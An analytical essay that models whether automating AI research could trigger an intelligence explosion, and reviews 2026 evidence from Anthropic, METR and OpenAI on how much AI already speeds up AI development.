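Here L is the number of researchers and δ (delta) is the productivity of each. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's work when they work at the same time, so Jones takes it to be at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a field needs four times as many researchers to make discoveries twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

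Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ ÷ A^β. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown too.

AI changes the model because better technology can supply the researchers directly. Suppose AI does all the research and A is its algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals C × A, where C is the computing power available. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

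dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

This has the same form as the first equation, with r equal to 1 + λ − β. If computing power stays fixed, growth therefore accelerates when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, growth is 15 per cent faster after each doubling. If β is 0.8, growth is 13 per cent slower.

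Ord considers models of this kind something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, instead ask whether the returns to software research are greater or less than 1. In Jones's notation, the return is the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. The two tests therefore always agree on whether growth accelerates.

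The ratio is also easier to measure. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, increases in research effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of new ideas. It follows that

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort.

If efficiency doubles every time effort doubles, for example, the return is 1. But the ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly growth would accelerate. A λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.4 give a return of 1.25, and each doubling of efficiency then takes 7 per cent less time than the last. A λ of 1 and a β of 0.8 give the same return, but each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last.

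### Improvement comes in steps

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain helped with research immediately. But a better AI system can't help until someone has trained and deployed it. Ord shows that this delay, the generation time, matters a great deal.

Suppose each generation adds A² to A. Starting from 1, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the continuous version of this rule, A becomes infinite at t = 1. But if every generation takes a year, A is finite at every date, because only finitely many generations have passed and each has added a finite amount. The same holds for any rule, however large the gains, if every generation takes at least some fixed minimum time.

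Ord's Singularity Theorem states exactly when growth in steps is singular. Both of these conditions must hold:

- the generation times, added up over infinitely many generations, come to a finite total;
- the gains, added up in the same way, grow without limit.

Exceeding one condition can't make up for missing the other. Suppose the *n*th generation takes 1/*n* as long as the first. The total time then has no limit, although it takes 12,367 generations to pass ten times the length of the first. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 as long as the first, the total is finite, at about 100 times the length of the first, and growth is singular even if the gain in each generation shrinks as 1/*n*. With the 1/*n* times, growth isn't singular even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A.

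The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985, which works like Yudkowsky's example of chip engineers. If AI systems took over the work behind Moore's law, each doubling of computer speed would halve the time to the next. If the first doubling took two years, the total would be

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that in such a model it is enough for computer speed to rise with the square of the generation number, rather than exponentially. A rise only in proportion to that number is not enough.

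A minimum generation time would eventually reduce growth in Solomonoff's model to ordinary exponential growth. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but after that speed doubles every month, or increases about 4,000-fold a year.

Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. Some loops in AI development, such as changing the program that runs a model, take seconds, but each affects only a small part of the whole. Ord therefore pictures an explosion that speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, continues as a fast exponential once that time reaches its minimum, and finally levels off.

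In the speeding-up phase, growth would be faster than exponential but would not reach infinity in a finite time. A continuous process can behave this way too. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes to the growth of A in proportion to the logarithm of A because researchers learn a little from one another. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2 and 1.1 million at t = 3. Ray Kurzweil preferred an equation of this form because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

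So rapidly rising growth rates would not be evidence of a coming mathematical singularity. Ord acknowledges that this is limited comfort. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the curve's shape, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, also finds that the length of the development cycle limits the speed of an explosion. His model uses a reproduction number, like the one in epidemiology, which is the research productivity gained from an increase in AI ability divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one cycle to the next. If it is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however many computers a company buys. Buying more computers speeds up progress without changing the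 number, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the number is above 1.

Burtsev's explosions can also be temporary. In his basic example, progress through a research approach runs from 0 to 1, and at point *x* the difficulty rises at a rate of 2 ÷ (1 − *x*). If the feedback stays at 5, the reproduction number starts at 2.5, falls to 1 when *x* is 0.6, and falls to 0.5 when *x* is 0.8. A new approach could start the process again.

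Several companies together may also cross the threshold when none would alone. Suppose that each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a similar improvement there and 0.4 at the other, through published research or staff who change jobs. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 improvements across the two companies.

### How quickly ideas have become harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, is the standard evidence on β. Its main result, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, is that steady growth has required more and more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In Jones's terms, this means β is well above zero.

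Sceptics, including Thorstad, have cited this pattern as evidence against an explosion. But if AI labour grows with the technology, whether an explosion happens depends on whether β is greater than λ.

In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21.5 times. The return to research was therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1, even though each doubling needed about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If Solomonoff's model includes this extra effort, each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the last instead of 50 per cent, and the series ends after about 4.7 years instead of four. The rising difficulty of finding ideas would therefore have delayed that explosion only slightly. The time needed to build factories and the physical limits of chips are much better objections to it.

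The evidence for software is thinner. Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson and a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Both conclude that progress in software would not sustain its own acceleration without some further feedback, such as AI doing the research. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports a similar finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who show that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But this is again evidence that β is above zero, and β still has to be compared with λ.

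People disagree at least as much about λ. Naam points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that Eth and Davidson's illustrative model assumes twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which means λ is 1. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That implies a λ of nearly 1.4, above the maximum in Jones's model.

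Naam argues that experiments with teams of AI agents support much lower values of λ. More agents solve many problems faster, but in the larger tests their ability to solve harder problems rose only with the logarithm of their number, or more slowly. If λ were 0.1, doubling the rate of discovery would take 1,024 times as many agents, and research would accelerate only if β were below 0.1. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, but Naam says nobody has measured how much the additional agents contributed.

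Naam's evidence gives good reason to doubt that a million copies of a model would accomplish as much as a million researchers. But much of AI research is a search through many small and largely separate ideas. In the contest to train a small language model quickly, METR traced most of the speed-up to shallow and moderately deep ideas. Agents can look for such ideas in parallel, and Naam accepts that returns on independent jobs can be roughly proportional to the number of agents. λ is therefore probably higher for AI research than his tests suggest, at least until the smaller ideas run out.

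### Computing power for experiments

More AI researchers may not help much if they have to share the same computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the computing power for experiments stays fixed, and the two were equally important at the start. If each can fully replace the other, research becomes about 50 times as fast. If every idea needs an experiment and the computers are already busy, research becomes no faster. In an intermediate case, where research output is the square root of the product of labour and computing power, it becomes ten times as fast.

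In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closest to the truth, using changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power. The two are good substitutes if companies replace researchers with computing power when it gets cheaper, but companies need both if they keep buying them in much the same proportions. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether larger models require larger experiments. If they do, a company with ten times the computing power might not be able to run any more useful experiments than before.

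Better algorithms may also need more computing power to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress had raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which AI capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of computing power and algorithmic quality. With 100 units of computing power, raising quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further, even to 1,000, adds nothing without more computing power.

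Another explanation is more favorable to the view that software alone will produce an intelligence explosion. Companies have bought more computing power every year, so researchers have had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed amount. AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of computers might find such algorithms. Past data can't show whether they would, because the supply has never stopped growing.

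Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that this dispute needs new tests more than new arguments. In the most direct test, a company would randomly assign its research teams different amounts of staff and computing power, then compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, which would be cheaper, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still.

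### Fifteen per cent for each point

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know exactly how labour, AI and computing power combine. They divide the feedback loop into three links, each of which is an elasticity, and multiply them. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

The return to research is again the ratio λ/β. In a rough calculation it equals 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year.

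They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Past data suggest that about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency adds one point, which makes the last elasticity about 6.5. (They define capability as e raised to the power of the index, so that one more point always means the same proportional gain.)

Raising the index by one point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency. New ideas are then harder to find, and with a return of 1, keeping up the pace takes 15 per cent more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if the extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have crossed this threshold if switching to it had raised the company's research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

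Nobody has measured this directly, so Cunningham and colleagues compare models further apart. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet was released in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 per cent a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15 per cent a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold.

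Multiplying 9 per cent by 6.5 gives a loop with a strength of about 0.6, where 1 is the threshold. A loop below the threshold still speeds up research, because part of each gain returns as research effort and produces further, smaller gains. If outside inputs keep growing as before, a loop of strength *s* eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). A strength of 0.5 doubles the growth rate, and 0.6 multiplies it by 2.5. Progress at Anthropic could therefore have roughly doubled in speed, as METR estimates, with the loop still below the threshold.

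The 9 per cent estimate is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think Anthropic's staff very likely overestimated their gain, and faster work by people does not speed up the part of research that depends on computing power.

But the average may also understate the gain from the newest models. Suppose that AI had made researchers 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all sixteen. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last eight points would have added about 15 per cent, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

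### Why the estimates differ

Naam concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2. He links this estimate to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the gap comes more from the numerical inputs than from the theory.

One method in that model gives a result in Naam's range. It treats a better AI system as equivalent to more copies of the old one. Data from 2023 imply that one more point on the index is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If running AI researchers accounts for a tenth of a company's research spending, and the company divides its money efficiently, that many more copies would raise total research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent, which is a tenth to a fifth of the required 15 per cent. The increase would reach 15 per cent only if running AI researchers accounted for at least half of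 research spending.

The tenth in this example is an assumption, because companies don't publish the real figure, which is also changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The method may also undervalue better models. If a new model can do something that no number of old ones could, counting it as 30 per cent more copies misses most of the benefit. Naam's own evidence that adding agents does little for harder problems partly supports this objection.

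The return to research is just as uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs, in Gundlach and colleagues' work, to tenfold for all improvements in AI software, in a 2026 analysis by Anson Ho. If research effort triples every year and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold moves as follows:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research productivity needed for each point |
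|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, an effect of 9 per cent per point is already above the threshold. But if companies have been increasing their research effort much more than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold is higher. OpenAI's rapid increase in the use of AI for coding suggests that some have.

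*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper by the economics researcher Karthik Tadepalli for the AI policy organisation GovAI, tries to account for this uncertainty. In Tadepalli's model, AI speeds up research in two ways. Greater capability lets it take over more research tasks, and greater efficiency lets it do more work on those tasks with the same computers. Both have to improve fast enough. If only capability improves, AI has to spread a fixed number of computers over more and more tasks, and if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research.

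Tadepalli ran many simulations with different plausible values for the unknown quantities, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. Capability appears to be improving fast enough for an explosion, but efficiency is close to the borderline. Doubt about the growth of efficiency accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the result, so the 49 per cent figure is not a precise forecast. The simulations extend past trends and include no growth in computing power or human labour, so they don't allow for a new method that changes the trends or for an unnoticed shortage.

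These estimates make it more likely than not that the software loop was below the threshold in mid-2026, but another year of progress, or a correction to one of the numbers, could change the answer. The threshold is also lower for a company that can turn better AI into more money and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues add separate terms for these economic loops, so a software loop of 0.6 would need only another 0.4 from those terms to reach a total of 1.

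### Measurements that would narrow the range

AI companies already have, or could collect, the most useful numbers. If they published the computing power used to train each new model, researchers could estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown since 2024, when good public data became scarce. A breakdown of research spending into staff, experiments and AI labour would show how fast research effort has grown, and would replace the assumed tenth with a measured figure. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) explains that an evaluator of AI risks wants such data to know whether to expect the already rapid growth in capabilities to accelerate.

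Figures on spending would also help to separate feedback from growth in resources. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, some critics replied that the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of the acceleration. But training is only one use of computing power, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without growth in outside resources.

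Measuring how AI capability affects research productivity requires an experiment. A company could randomly assign older and newer models to comparable research teams, give each team the same computing power, and count the improvements that still work in a large training run. Models one point apart would be too close, because a 15 per cent difference between a few teams could easily be chance. With models five points apart, the threshold of 15 per cent a point would mean a doubling of research output, 9 per cent a point would mean an increase of about half, and Naam's estimate would mean an increase of between 8 and 16 per cent. A moderately large trial could distinguish between these results.

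Companies would have to repeat the trial as their models improved. Ord notes that no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will be singular, because that depends on how the returns and the generation time change at every later stage. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times kept falling while each extra point still brought at least 15 per cent more research, progress would keep accelerating. If they stopped falling at, say, three months, growth could still be extremely fast, but its speed would depend on how much each generation improved on the last.

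## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

Published estimates of how much AI sped up work at the leading AI companies in 2026 range from about 1.4 to 12 times. They differ mainly because they measure different things. An engineer can produce eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research, and a researcher who works three times as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

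### Code and staff surveys

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. But the share of code that AI writes is poor evidence of how much AI speeds up the work, because someone who had Claude write every line might spend as long checking the code as they would have spent writing it.

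The amount of code per person is slightly better evidence. It was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, then rose to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that staff now give Claude work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its previous rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them.

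In March 2026 Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using its model Claude Mythos Preview with what they would produce without any AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a February risk report, and criticised its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR added that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

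The self-reported gains have since grown much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these ratings, which came from informal Slack polls, very weak evidence because staff put little effort into answering and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

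An outside estimate from the spring was far lower. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, and at 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. It appeared before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model its staff were rating, so some of the gap may reflect a real increase in the speed-up.

### From code to research

In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa (2026) worked out what eight times as much code might mean for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting results, and that AI helps only with the coding. A standard formula from economics then gives

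research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5.

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. If every piece of code instead needed a matching amount of other work, even instantaneous coding would only free up the half of the day researchers used to spend on it. They could do twice as much other work, and would need only twice as much code. So the eightfold rise means either that extra code is useful without matching work, or that researchers are writing a lot of code that isn't worth much. Kwa's estimate stays close to 2.8 under a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly.

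They may not. Kwa notes that coding with AI can be fun, and that people at METR produce a lot of barely useful code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. The next table shows how much some of these possibilities matter.

| Assumption about the new code | Gain in each researcher's output |
|---|---|
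| Every line is worth as much as before | 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| The same, and AI also needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Research also needs computers for experiments. Kwa cites a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed of research may rise with labour to the power of 0.55 and with computing power to the power of 0.45. If computing power stays the same, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make research about 1.7 times as fast. The exponents are rough guesses, but they show how the amount of code could really rise eightfold while the speed of research less than doubles.

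Checking the code takes time too. One study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the recent AI-written changes that passed automatic tests. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue.

### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because it measures how long work takes with and without AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding which of their tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took about 20 per cent longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

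The slowdown is limited evidence about 2026, because the developers used much weaker models and some had little experience with them. But the trial is still the best evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI is helping them, which is a good reason to distrust answers such as "four times" and "12 times".

It is also the source of the 1.83 in Kwa's table. Ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they wrote more lines with AI. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.6.

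METR could not run a comparable trial later because developers were too unwilling to work without AI, so the most rigorous measurement of how much AI speeds up programmers is based on models that are now far out of date. Kwa takes the developers' reluctance as a sign that the benefit had become large. That seems right, though people may also refuse to give up a tool because it makes work more pleasant. Kwa also cites a METR survey in which engineers and researchers reported an average gain of about two times, but this survey has the same weakness as Anthropic's.

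### Tests of research skill

Other tests measure how well AI does parts of a researcher's job. Anthropic has each new model try to make a small AI training program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program is, so nobody should expect real training to become 52 times as fast, and the comparison between models is more informative. As with AlphaEvolve, people had chosen the goal and how to score it in advance.

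Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. A group of agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

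Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then had its models propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's idea was better than the researcher's. It judged the model's idea better 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview.

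Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. It repeated the test on 127 moments when they had chosen well, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence of improvement between models, since Anthropic tested both on the same moments, but with 129 cases chance could move each figure by eight or nine points.

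Better choices would matter a lot, because a shortage of computing power for experiments is one of the main reasons to expect the feedback loop to be weak. A company whose AI got the same results from half as many experiments would in effect double its computing power for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents, that alone would make research about 1.4 times as fast. But Anthropic's test doesn't measure such savings. It also doesn't show whether a model can decide which problems are worth working on, which Anthropic still considers a human strength.

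### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster than before, and then ask why. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR's staff interviewed about 15 people and saw internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

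METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability jointly from the results, so not every model has to be run on every test. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To look for an acceleration, analysts plot the scores against time, fit two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, and compare their slopes.

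METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so much of the uncertainty comes from choices that the confidence interval doesn't cover. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. It suggested that this might be because the scores of Anthropic's older models are too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

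The index has other weaknesses. It may overstate progress in general because it consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this very uncertain. It was confident that training computing power had not started to grow faster. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, though METR found them hard to interpret. If the pace of progress doubled, 80 per cent of the rise would mean that AI alone had brought it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. That is close to the 1.7 that follows from Kwa's estimate and Greenblatt's exponents, but both numbers are too rough for the agreement to mean much. METR also thinks that other causes played a large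 part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help other developers go faster too.

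His reason is serious, but Anthropic's own public statements show why outside checks matter. In August 2026 its public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The public statement was narrowly accurate but misleading. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

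METR's independence and access make this the strongest evidence on how fast research is moving inside one company. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking less likely. The evidence that AI caused the acceleration is weaker, because it rests on ruling out one alternative explanation, on interviews, and on data the public can't see.

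### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different measure, its models' loss on the company's own code. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In November 2026 Pachocki released the figures for models since 2022 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability given to the correct piece rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the last of these models.

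OpenAI published pretraining losses for 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This is striking because each further cut in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computing power, so steady growth in computing power should produce smaller and smaller cuts.

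The sevenfold figure probably exaggerates the change, because the earlier pace was unusually slow. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year, yet OpenAI released the two models within about a year of each other. The loss then barely changed for almost three years. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, and that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. Some of the acceleration in 2026 may be a return to faster progress in pretraining after a long pause.

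The measurement is also in doubt. In 2024 OpenAI changed how it divides text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so if the company did not correct for the change, the newer models would look worse than they are and progress in the slow years would look slower than it was. But this could not explain a bend in 2026. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small.

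Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. So the loss record is good evidence that pretraining has sped up, but not that AI is the main reason. METR reached a different conclusion, but about another company, Anthropic, and using a measure that also depends on later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's own loss record in December and stressed that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

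### A faster pace or a strengthening loop

Even if AI has doubled the speed of research, it won't necessarily keep speeding it up. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index. The table shows three things that could happen after AI starts to help.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| A lasting doubling of the pace | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
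| A loop that keeps strengthening | 10 | 20 | 30 | 45 |

After a year the three are identical, and METR's comparison covers only about a year since October 2025.

In the spring, it was reasonable to think that Anthropic's models had made a single jump. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, but Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released later, scored only about one point above it. A single jump became harder to believe after Anthropic gave METR the scores of three unreleased models that it had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that including these models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that anyone looking only at public models could still have seen one big step and an unchanged trend.

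METR's method can't distinguish between the two remaining explanations, a lasting doubling of the pace and a feedback loop that keeps strengthening, because two straight lines can't show a slope that keeps rising. Epoch AI, a research group, compared straight lines with curves that bend upwards. Three of its four measures, including METR's time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. But a pair of separate straight lines predicted new data best, and the acceleration seems to have come from the arrival of reasoning models. That pattern is more consistent with a new method permanently raising the pace than with continuous feedback. It may not last, because language models have become much more useful to researchers in 2026.

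Evidence about what AI contributes is more directly relevant to the loop. METR believes that AI's share of the acceleration has grown since late 2025. Its interviewees said that AI still helps mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic's test on past research sessions suggests that models are also getting better at choosing what to try next, one of the main jobs left to people. We would expect these changes if the loop were strengthening, but they don't show that it is, because the next improvements may be harder to find. A loop of constant strength could also produce a lasting doubling of the pace of progress while its share of the acceleration rose for a time.

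METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more information.

Revenue buys the computers for the next round of AI development, but faster growth in AI companies' combined revenue does not by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined rate rose towards Anthropic's, which would have happened even if neither company had sped up.

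### Figures the companies could publish

The most useful single release would be a list of every large model a company has trained, including those it never sold, with the date training ended, the model's score on a fixed set of tests and its loss on a shared set of texts. Anyone could then check whether the pace of progress was still rising, without waiting for an evaluator to visit. The shared texts would also let people compare companies, as long as every company measured loss per character, since models divide text up differently.

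Companies could publish the growth of their computing power alongside these scores, with separate figures for training and experiments. They could set October 2025 at 100 and report only changes from it, which would reveal less to competitors than the totals would. McCandlish's strongest objection, that the details would show others how to go faster, applies much more to descriptions of methods than to growth rates.

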